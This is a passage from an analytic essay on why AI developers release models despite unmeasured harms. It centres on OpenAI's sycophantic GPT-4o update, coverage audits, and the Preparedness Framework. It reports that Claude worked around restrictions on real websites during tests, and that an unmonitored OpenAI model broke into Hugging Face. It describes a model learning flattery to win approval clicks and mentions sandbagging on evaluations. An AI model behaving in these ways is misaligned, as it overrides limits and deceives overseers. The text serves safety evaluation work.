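The expected shares come from the 93 students who saw the full tree. They gave 7.8% to "other" and a combined 39.0% to the starting system, ignition and mischief, so "other" should have received 46.8% when those three branches were removed. It rose by only 6.2 points, to 14.0%. Most of the remainder went to the battery, fuel and engine, which were still shown.

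The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better than this suggests, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Both groups of mechanics were small, but even by these figures they overlooked more than half of what was missing.

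In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If managers respond the same way to a list of evaluations, a missing harm would make the whole release look safer. The listed harms would also look like a larger part of the problem, which might encourage the company to spend its next testing budget on them. Adding a line for "other harms" would not be enough to prevent this, since the students' tree had a similar line.

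The comparison calls for caution because participants divided a fixed total of 100 failures, whereas managers don't usually estimate what share of all possible harm each test covers. Participants may also have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, along with two others: ambiguity and how easily causes come to mind. A manager who assumes that the evaluation team has covered everything important is relying on similar trust, which can be reasonable if the team is good and had enough time.

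Listing a harm can cause the opposite error. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, where leading scientists soon regretted drawing public attention to remote risks. A company that lists the harm the employee is worried about should expect some people to overestimate its likelihood.

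### Commercial pressure

A company can also judge a harm correctly and release anyway, because other people will bear most of the loss. Suppose that a harm has probability *p* and would cause a total loss *L*, that the company bears a share *s* of that loss, and that delaying the release would cost the company *D*. A company that cares only about its own losses will release when

*s* × *p* × *L* < *D*

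In the earlier example, release carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and delay costs 5 units. A company that bears the whole loss compares an expected loss of 10 with the cost of 5, and delays. If it bears only a fifth of the loss, its expected loss falls to 2, and it releases. A better estimate of the harm would then change the decision only if the estimate were much higher. A strongly ambiguity-averse manager at the same company, acting on a worst-case probability of 5%, would compare a loss of 10 with the cost of 5 and delay, so ambiguity aversion would partly offset the commercial pressure.

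OpenAI had strong reasons to want people to use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, told them that OpenAI had begun tracking usage closely in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage mattered. The company's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. They often do, but they also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and the return rate does not distinguish between these two reasons.

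The pressure to grow continued after the failed launch, even as OpenAI took the harm more seriously and measured it. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that its newer, safer model, GPT-5, was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less validating, and it estimated from a sample of conversations after the model's release that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

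Commercial incentives do not always favour a release, however. HH embarrassed OpenAI within hours, when its most vocal users complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits over its chatbot. Public complaints and lawsuits make the company bear a larger share of a loss. They are likely to work better for sudden, obvious failures than for the slow loss of judgement that the employee fears, which users might never trace to the chatbot.

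### Harms that are easier to test

Some harms may also go untested without any bias, because their tests take much longer to build. Suppose one test takes a week to build and would prevent an expected loss of 6 units, while another takes ten weeks and would prevent an expected loss of 20. The first prevents 6 units per week of work and the second only 2. A sensible team with enough quick tests to choose from would build those first, even though this delays the test for the larger harm.

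This order of work is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating the postponed harm as zero. The team knows the second test is missing and can say so at the release meeting. Ease of testing can explain why there are no data on a harm, but not why nobody raises the gap or gives it any weight.

For sycophancy, even the lack of data is hard to excuse on these grounds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had already begun work on its own. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should definitely have had such tests, though he questions what they would have shown. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the failure occurred because OpenAI could not measure the signal that the model was odd. That may be a fair description of the company's tools in April 2025, but a competitor had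 built a test three years earlier, so the harm could be measured and OpenAI had not yet got round to testing for it.

The explanation fits emotional dependence better, which is closer to the employee's worry. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to analyse more than 4,000 survey responses and follow 981 people for a month to study how ChatGPT affected its users. Few companies could repeat that before every update.

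### What each explanation predicts

These explanations would be easier to tell apart if a company could change one thing about a release decision at a time. Suppose it prepares several versions of the same report on the chatbot update. One leaves out the employee's worry, and the others express it in words, as a range of 0 to 5%, or as a rough figure of 1%. The best estimate is the same in every version. In a separate comparison, delaying the update would hurt the company less, perhaps because a rival has postponed its own launch.

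| Explanation | Worry included in words | Range of 0–5% | Rough figure of 1% | Cheaper delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | More caution than a 1% chance justifies | More caution than a 1% chance justifies | Less caution than with words or a range, if people trust the figure | Delay more likely |
| Quantification fixation | Little effect beside the test scores | More weight than words | At least as much weight as a range | More effect if the report puts a number on the saving |
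| Missing from the list | Large effect | Little more than words | Little more than words | No effect while the worry is missing |
| Commercial pressure | Little effect, unless the company may have to answer for the harm | Little effect, with the same exception | Little effect, with the same exception | Large effect |
| Ease of testing | Little effect without a practical test | Little effect unless new evidence supports the range | Little effect unless new evidence supports the figure | Delay more likely, since there is time to build a test |

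Replacing the words or the range with a single figure would be the best way to separate ambiguity aversion from quantification fixation. A manager who is averse to ambiguity should become less cautious because the odds are clearer, while one who gives extra weight to numbers should take the worry more seriously than when it was only in words. But 1% may look negligible beside test scores in the nineties, so a company would have to try larger figures too.

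Adding the worry to the list in words would test whether leaving it out had been the main problem. A large effect could also mean that managers fear blame for ignoring a written warning, so the company would need to compare reports that outsiders might later read with reports that would stay internal.

Lowering the cost of delay is a weaker test, because almost anyone who weighs costs and benefits would then delay more readily. But the result would point to commercial pressure if the cost of delay had a large effect and the description of the harm had almost none.

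A company could test most of this without risking a real launch. It could take the report on a past update, randomly assign reviewers different versions of it, and ask each whether to release the update.

### How well the explanations fit GPT-4o

Several of OpenAI's decisions in April 2025 can serve as rough tests in place of such an experiment. When OpenAI decided to launch HH, it had numbers for the benefits but only a verbal description of the concern. Ambiguity aversion should have made managers more cautious about a model that testers found odd for reasons they could not fully explain. OpenAI launched it anyway, so either any such aversion was too weak to prevent the launch, or the company was even more worried about the unknown consequences of waiting.

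Quantification fixation and commercial pressure both fit the launch well. The numbers in favour of HH measured how much people liked the model and how often they came back, and the company had commercial reasons to increase both. It is impossible to tell from one decision whether managers trusted these figures because they were numbers or because high figures were good for business.

The evidence also had a flaw that even a careful manager might have missed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then used the same kind of feedback to judge it in the trial. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a trial, so managers could have overestimated the good result without any special attachment to numbers.

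The managers may also have had a better reason to discount the testers. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they objected to most updates, the managers could reasonably have given one more objection little weight. People know about this case because it went wrong, and similar decisions that ended well would have attracted far less attention.

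OpenAI's study with MIT makes quantification fixation seem a less complete explanation, because the study quantified a concern and the company still did not act on it promptly. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and the researchers proposed encouraging users to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at the company thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the proposal made no progress for months. Commercial pressure could explain the delay, since breaks might reduce use. So could ordinary scientific caution, because people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot more often.

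OpenAI went back to the March version, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates, which included that one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI already knew about the sycophancy by then, so its absence from a list cannot explain the choice. Managers may have given the measured gains too much weight, or they may have reasonably judged that those gains justified accepting a milder form of the problem.

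OpenAI had acted on an unmeasured harm before. In 2020, some of its staff became worried about people who were emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Their evidence was mostly distressed forum posts and one researcher's own trials of the model. After an internal debate, OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Commercial pressure could explain why OpenAI acted then but not in 2025, since restricting one outside developer probably cost it much less than holding back its main product would have. The company had also not yet begun to track usage closely, so it had fewer numbers to weigh against the concern.

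A combination of commercial pressure and too much trust in the available numbers fits these decisions best. Without a sycophancy test, OpenAI could more easily give in to both. Ambiguity aversion fits worst, at least for the final decision, though it may have influenced which tests OpenAI had built by then.

All of this evidence concerns one company. OpenAI wrote its account within days of withdrawing the update and had reason to attribute the release to honest misjudgement rather than the pursuit of growth. The journalists' sources had their own interests, and some spoke with the company's approval. The experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Slovic and colleagues tested individuals making judgements on their own, not committees deciding on a release. Better evidence may come from the courts or regulators. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported in June that 42 state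 attorneys general had demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention. Those records might show whether managers discussed return rates when they decided to launch HH, and how clearly the testers had described what was wrong with it.

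## Finding the harms that no evaluation covers

In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although a competitor had built one in 2022. A coverage audit is meant to catch gaps like this before a launch. A team lists the harms a model could plausibly cause, checks which of them the evaluation suite gives evidence on, and records the rest. The suite's coverage is the share of the listed harms that it gives evidence on.

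### How to audit coverage

The team should list the possible harms before looking at the tests. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw a shortened list of causes overlooked most of what was missing, and a team that starts from the company's test results is likely to overlook untested harms in the same way. Ideally, some of the people who write the list have never seen the evaluation suite.

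The team then matches each test with a harm on the list. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two are connected. A test measures an attribute (an observable property) of some component of the system. If the attribute goes outside safe limits, the system is in a hazardous condition, which can lead to a harm that someone experiences.

In a refusal test about self-harm, the component is the model's output, and the attribute is how often the model declines to describe a method. The hazard is that the model describes one, and the harm is that a user gets hurt. Once the team has written this out, they can see that the test doesn't cover a user who never asks about methods but grows more hopeless over weeks of conversation, so that harm needs its own row.

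A test also needs a criterion, the score at which the company would start to worry. Only 26.9% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed had one. Without one, a team can record a score every month without knowing whether it signals danger.

Next, the team marks each harm that lacks usable evidence as untested, measured by a poor proxy, or unquantified. It cannot list harms it has not foreseen, so for those it can only record who searched, for how long and by what methods.

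Finally, the team records the rows that are still empty, along with who looked for a test, where they looked and why they found nothing suitable. The people who approve the release should see these rows even if the company's rules do not let such harms block a launch.

### What published tests and release reports leave out

The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues suggests what an audit is likely to find.

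| What the benchmark tests for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | A fixed set of prompts that have got past models' restrictions before |
| New forms of risks that researchers already understand | 33 | A program that keeps altering a prompt until it gets past the restrictions |
| Failures that researchers have documented but safety testers neglect | 5 | Worse performance on unfamiliar data |
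| Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 | Several models interacting, which revealed herd behaviour |

Perez and colleagues used language models to write the questions for the other benchmark designed to find unforeseen risks. They found unexpected behaviours, including sycophancy, so open-ended testing can reveal the kind of fault that OpenAI missed.

Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. 143 (68%) rely on single-turn exchanges, in which the model answers one message with no earlier conversation. A model that gradually encourages someone to depend on it could pass all 143.

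To find the benchmarks, Yu and colleagues searched preprints and the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics venues for papers that mentioned benchmarks and a term such as "privacy" or "red teaming". Two researchers first labelled ten items as a trial and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each set of labels. After 160 benchmarks, the team found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, but continued to 210 to make sure.

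Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. The smallest categories are the least certain, since reclassifying three benchmarks could more than double the number designed to find unforeseen risks. The search also favoured fixed tests, because a red-teaming exercise or a study of real users would have appeared only if its authors mentioned benchmarks. The review therefore probably understates how much open-ended searching researchers do. It also can't show what companies test privately.

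Many harms build up gradually, but researchers often measure them only once. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers on fairness, privacy, trust and other ethical principles. Only a few papers, all on energy use or emissions, discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring. No paper traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users had experienced.

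A short test can miss a harm that builds up over time. Suppose that each day of using a chatbot makes a person 1% less likely than the day before to make a decision without consulting it. After 100 days, that likelihood would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original level. A one-day test would have to detect a 1% change, which ordinary differences between people could easily hide.

The papers in that review date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the systems they studied had a single purpose. Researchers have since studied chatbot users for longer periods, including in a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT. The review is therefore better evidence of a long-standing habit in the field than of what tests exist today.

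Developers' reports have gaps too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published at a model's release with 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. The researchers scored the detail given on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a result detailed enough to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for these subjects, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out.

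Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders, who depend on companies to disclose the facts, rarely covered these conditions either. Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average score of 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined overall, though it recovered somewhat in that last quarter.

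The environmental scores count against the idea that developers pay most attention to whatever they can calculate. Energy use and emissions are easier to quantify than most social impacts, and some developers had previously reported them in detail. Comments from two of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed suggested commercial pressure. One said the environment had become a touchy subject and "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A third interviewee thought that offensive and sensitive content received more attention because it was easier to define and measure, which fits the ease-of-testing explanation.

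Reuel and colleagues scored what developers published, but a company may run tests that it never mentions. An auditor inside the company can check for unpublished tests, while an outsider who finds no test in the release report should ask the company before concluding that none exists.

### Ways of listing harms

A team can draw up its list of harms in several ways, and each has its own blind spots.

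| Method | What a team is likely to find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies and checklists | Familiar kinds of harm, quickly | Harms that fall outside the categories |
| Hazard analysis | Harms from parts that work as intended but interact badly | Losses that the analysts did not think to name |
| Incident databases | Harms that have already happened, including surprising ones | Slow harms, and harms that nobody traced to an AI system |
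| Affected users | Harms that matter in daily life | Harms that users do not notice, or that fall on someone else |
| Open-ended testing | Unexpected behaviour by the model | Effects that take months to appear |

Existing taxonomies are the easiest place to start. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), for instance, draws on earlier research that named discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy as harms. But every taxonomy leaves something out. The seven subjects that Reuel and colleagues used exclude effects on people and society that depend on how a product is used. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a team that adopted those seven as its list would have no entry for the employee's worry about users' judgement.

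Hazard analysis takes more work. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that function correctly. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI. Its four steps fit the GPT-4o update well:

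1. Name the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss would be a user making a damaging decision, and the hazard would be a chatbot that endorses whatever the user already thinks.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they receive. OpenAI controlled the model through training, and received clicks and usage figures in return.
3. Ask when each action could be unsafe, whether because someone takes it, omits it or does it at the wrong time. Rewarding the model for a thumbs-up was unsafe if users approved of flattery.
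4. Work out how the unsafe action could come about. OpenAI could mistake approval for benefit, because it had no routine feedback on how users fared after the conversation.

This account does not require anything to have malfunctioned. But the analysis is much easier with hindsight. A team working in March 2025 would first have had to think of flattery as a hazard.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried the method on a system that warns of infections in premature babies, another that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They concluded that the main steps apply to AI with some changes. They chose the cases partly because they could work closely with the developers, so the results show that the method is workable under good conditions. The method also takes time. The insulin study involved monthly meetings for eight months, and the image generator study involved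 eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

Aviation engineers agree that a crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether a close attachment to a chatbot is one. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) extends STPA to psychological harm by having analysts name psychological losses in the first step. A chatbot team could do the same, but it would still have to decide which losses to include.

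Incident reports can reveal harms that a team might never think of by imagining what a chatbot could say. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research on users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when faced with its shutdown. The shutdown caused this harm, not the chatbot's replies, so testing those replies would not have found it. However, incident reports cannot show how common a harm is, because nobody reports conversations that go well.

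Users can describe harms that developers cannot see. Yu and colleagues point out that even disagreement between groups about how bad a harm is can be informative. A user who is losing confidence in their own judgement may be the last to notice, so it makes sense to ask their friends and relatives too.

The results of open-ended testing depend on who or what plays the user. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that automated red teaming with scripted users can miss cumulative effects, such as growing reliance on a system. They propose large panels of people who use commercial AI products for realistic tasks and describe what they do with them. They are promoting a forum that would run these trials, so they have an interest in the case for it, but their criticism of scripted users is sound because a script cannot come to rely on a system.

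### An example: a companion chatbot

Suppose the company with the worried employee decides to offer its chatbot as a companion for people who want friendship or emotional support. It plans to run four tests. One checks whether the model refuses sexual requests, and another checks whether an attacker can extract private data from it. The other two come from recent research.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to people in a suicidal crisis. A language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly person, at two stages of crisis, first having suicidal thoughts and then having made a plan. At each stage, each character had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbot set-ups, for a total of 960. A second model flagged harmful replies. Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation,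 compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots.

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They defined 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, and found that openly available language models could detect 12 of them satisfactorily in at least one set-up. The company plans to run a similar detector on conversations from its user trial.

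The team lists ten plausible harms and compares them with the tests.

| Plausible harm | Closest test | What is still missing | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandling a suicidal crisis | The crisis test | Real users, and crises that develop over weeks | Covered, within limits |
| Reinforcing delusions | Psychosis-bench, a published test that the company does not run | A run of the test on this product | Untested |
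| Encouraging an eating disorder | None in the suite, but the crisis test could be a model | New characters and expert advice | Untested |
| Giving worse support in some languages | None in the suite, but the crisis test could be a model | A comparison between languages | Untested |
| Sexual or romantic talk with a child | Refusal of sexual requests | Intimacy that develops without an explicit request | Poorly proxied |
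| Exposing intimate conversations | Extraction of private data from the model | Theft of stored conversations, or misuse by staff | Poorly proxied |
| Compulsive use | The overreliance detector | Whether the behaviour hurts the user | Poorly proxied |
| Withdrawal from friends and family | Flags in the crisis test for replies that displace human contact | Whether users actually see other people less | Poorly proxied |
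| Loss of confidence in one's own judgement | None | An agreed measure, and months of observation | Unquantified |
| Grief when the service ends or changes | None | Users who have already become attached | Unquantified |

Five rows are empty, and four more contain a number that is weak evidence about the harm. On a strict count, the suite covers one harm in ten, but that figure depends on how the team divides the list. If the team gave suicidal thoughts and suicidal plans separate rows, coverage would rise from 10% to 18% without any new testing. The team should therefore show decision-makers the rows as well as the percentage.

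The three untested harms are the easiest to deal with. Psychosis-bench already exists for one of them, and the company could adapt the crisis test for the other two. Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health could help with the design. Its prompts include cases where a teenager mentions a problem directly, hints at it, puts it into a role-play or reveals it over several messages.

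The team also has to check that each test covers the product people will use. Liao and colleagues note that existing mental-health benchmarks usually test a model directly, without the instructions and design features that a companion app adds. A good score for the underlying model may not hold for a version the company designed to keep people talking.

Harms measured by a poor proxy need the most careful reading. In the crisis test, the chatbot Grok 4.3 recognised the user's risk in 85.0% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful flags. A company that measured only recognition would have concluded that Grok handled crises well.

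The overreliance detector has a different weakness, because most people who showed signs of overreliance showed no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues found the signs in 63.2% of conversations and visible harm in only 10.5%. The true share of harm could be higher, because users do not tell a chatbot about every problem in their lives. The study also offers limited evidence on slow effects. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median chat history lasted about a tenth of a day, although a few long histories raised the average to 92 days.

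The company will launch without having quantified the last two harms. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of reduced confidence in personal judgement in the conversations they read, which makes the employee's worry more credible but does not show how large the harm is. To measure grief, the company would need users already attached to the companion, which it won't have before launch.

### Harms during testing

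Some harms occur before release, so they need rows too. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported in October that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on real websites during tests and internal use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had described an earlier case in July, when a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet.

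A companion chatbot is less likely to break into a computer system, but its tests can still hurt people. Trial users may confide in a version that turns out to be harmful, as happened on a larger scale with GPT-4o. Red teamers and moderators may spend their days reading about suicide and abuse. If researchers took the companion away from trial users to measure their grief, they would be causing that grief. The team therefore needs at least a first version of its list before testing starts, while it can still change the tests.

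### When to stop listing

Someone can always think of one more harm, so an audit without a stopping rule could go on for ever. The team can keep the list manageable by adding a row only if someone can explain who would get hurt, what the chatbot would do and how that would cause the harm. It can also merge suggestions that have the same cause and would need the same test. For example, the concern that users may lose sleep because they talk to the companion late at night fits under compulsive use. The concern that users will follow its medical advice does not fit any of the ten rows, so it becomes the eleventh.

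The team can stop when new suggestions keep fitting into existing rows. Yu and colleagues used a similar rule when they looked for new patterns in benchmarks. A company could treat each red-teaming session, user interview or set of incident reports as a batch, and stop after ten batches in a row have added no new rows. It should use every method of listing harms at least once before it starts counting, because ten similar red-teaming sessions would probably miss the same harms.

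Ten quiet batches are fairly weak evidence that further batches would reveal nothing new. If a share *q* of all batches would reveal a new harm, the chance that ten in a row reveal nothing is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This chance is still 5% when *q* is 26%, so the team could stop when about one in four further batches would reveal a new harm. With 50 quiet batches, the same 5% chance corresponds to a *q* of about 6%. The calculation assumes that the batches are independent and that future ones would be similar, and it does not measure how serious a missed harm would be. A team might reasonably stop after ten quiet batches for a minor update to the companion but require many more for its first release to teenagers.

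The company should choose the number before the search begins and record it with the list. If it chooses later, the team is likely to stop when the launch date arrives, whatever the last few batches revealed. A new incident or credible warning should reopen the list even after the team has reached its number.

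## Checking which harms a company's rules allow to block a release

A coverage audit gives the company with the worried employee a list of harms that its tests miss. The company's safety framework largely determines whether any of those harms can delay the launch, because developers usually promise to act only on the risks named in their frameworks. If the framework omits a harm, that harm can be excluded as a reason to block a release long before anyone discusses a particular model.

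### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework has a short list of Tracked Categories, the capabilities that the company measures before each major release. In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes all five tests below. The last column applies these tests to the employee's worry that people who consult the chatbot daily will stop making decisions for themselves.

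| Test | What OpenAI requires | The employee's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Passes only if someone can show how many small losses add up to a severe one |
| Measurable | The company can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Fails, at least for now |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Nobody knows |
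| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since people already relied on search engines and social media |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Fails, unless people cannot recover their judgement |

OpenAI says it set a high severity threshold so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. The net-new test excludes dangers that existed before today's AI models, and sudden harms meet the last test more easily than slow ones.

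Under the measurability test, OpenAI must be able to measure what a model can do, but it need not measure the harm itself. An untested harm can pass because a test could still be run. A harm should fail if it is unquantified or if its only proxy does not track it closely. An unforeseen harm fails the plausibility test because nobody has described how it would come about. For the employee's worry, there may also be no capability to measure, because a chatbot needs no special skill to make people rely on it.

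A harm that nobody can measure is also hard to prove severe. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 people made up 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, which implies about 800 million users. If weaker judgement cost each of them $250 on average, through bad purchases or poor career decisions, the total would be $200 billion, enough to count as severe. An average loss of $5 would total only $4 billion. Without a way to measure the loss, the employee cannot show which figure is closer.

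OpenAI names Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one influence on the five tests. Meta had published four very similar conditions about two months earlier but did not require that a risk be measurable. OpenAI therefore seems to have added the measurability requirement itself.

### What tracking changes

Before each release the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated evaluations of the tracked capabilities and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report and can ask for deeper study, such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials. If a model reaches the High threshold, the group also reviews a report on the model's safeguards. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's written rules require it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

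Leadership makes the final decision. The chief executive, or someone they choose, can act without waiting for the advisory group, but the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's framework covers every new frontier model, but it covers an incremental update only if the update makes the model significantly and unexpectedly more capable. The sycophantic GPT-4o update changed the model's manner more than its abilities, so it probably fell outside the framework.

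Events in August 2026 show how much tracking can matter. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

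In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

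OpenAI took most of these steps before it had a conclusive measurement of Astra, though the threshold was not its only reason to act, because the break-in gave it another. Anthropic likewise applied safeguards in its "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. In both cases the company already tracked the risk and had set a threshold for it, so it could act when it was unable to rule out that a model had reached that threshold. An untracked harm has no such threshold, however uncertain or worrying the evidence about it.

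Tracking a harm has limits too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity had been a Tracked Category for more than a year by then, but people still had to judge which models to monitor.

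### Capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not track

Some capabilities could contribute to severe harm but fail at least one of the five tests. OpenAI can place these in its Research Categories, of which version 2 has five:

- acting for long periods without human direction
- sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in evaluations
- surviving, replicating and gathering resources without human help
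- undermining the safeguards that people place on a model
- helping someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon.

For each of these, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better measurements and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the rules. The framework sets no deadline for moving a capability onto the tracked list.

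A Research Category can still affect a release. If OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging, it may assume the highest score the model could plausibly have achieved. If a model reaches a High threshold in cybersecurity, the company may also have to show that the model would not cause harm on its own initiative. These responses mostly make the rules for Tracked Categories stricter, and a worrying result in a Research Category does not by itself block a release.

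Nuclear weapons show that a harm's severity cannot make up for a lack of measurement. Few harms could be worse, yet version 2 moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the Research Categories. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so the difficulty of measurement was only part of the reason for the move.

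The Research Categories suit dangers that someone has already described. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) included a process for identifying unknown risks. In version 2, OpenAI instead reviews its tracked list periodically, or when it learns something significant. That may work as well in practice, but an outsider would find it harder to check whether anyone is looking for unknown risks.

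### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion, but version 2 removed it from the tracked list and did not make it a Research Category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, quotes the original Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

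OpenAI gave two main reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, because the framework covers only severe harms, and many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI said it would deal with the remaining dangers through other rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists a ban on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products.

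OpenAI did not specify which of the five tests persuasion had failed, but measurability is an obvious candidate. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside the company defended the decision, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The researcher also thought persuasion was a vaguer danger than a chemical attack or a cyberattack and had more good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A high score for persuasion could therefore be good or bad, depending on what the model persuades people of.

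But Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI would stop assessing its models for this risk before release, so it evidently had some kind of test. The tests may have tracked the danger poorly, but in that case a Research Category would have been a natural place to improve them. The bar for severity may explain the decision better, since it is hard to attribute thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to persuasion alone.

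Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to a child or to someone living under an authoritarian government. This objection challenges the severity test, which counts total damage and can miss a grave harm to a small group. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue, but offered no evidence that it was. OpenAI's stated reasons do not settle the question.

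Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies might drop risks from their rules just as their models were getting close to posing them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that even with advance warning, society could not defend itself against a model that can persuade almost anyone of anything, so a developer has to watch for that ability long before it appears. This argument seems strong for such an extreme capability but is weaker for everyday persuasion, where laws and public awareness probably help.

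Nine days after publishing version 2, OpenAI began to roll out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Keeping persuasion on the tracked list might not have prevented the release, because tests of whether a model can change people's minds might well have missed a model that agreed with them too readily. But persuasion was the item on the list closest to a concern about how a chatbot influences its ordinary users. After its removal, all three Tracked Categories concerned weapons, computer attacks or AI research.

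### The version now in force

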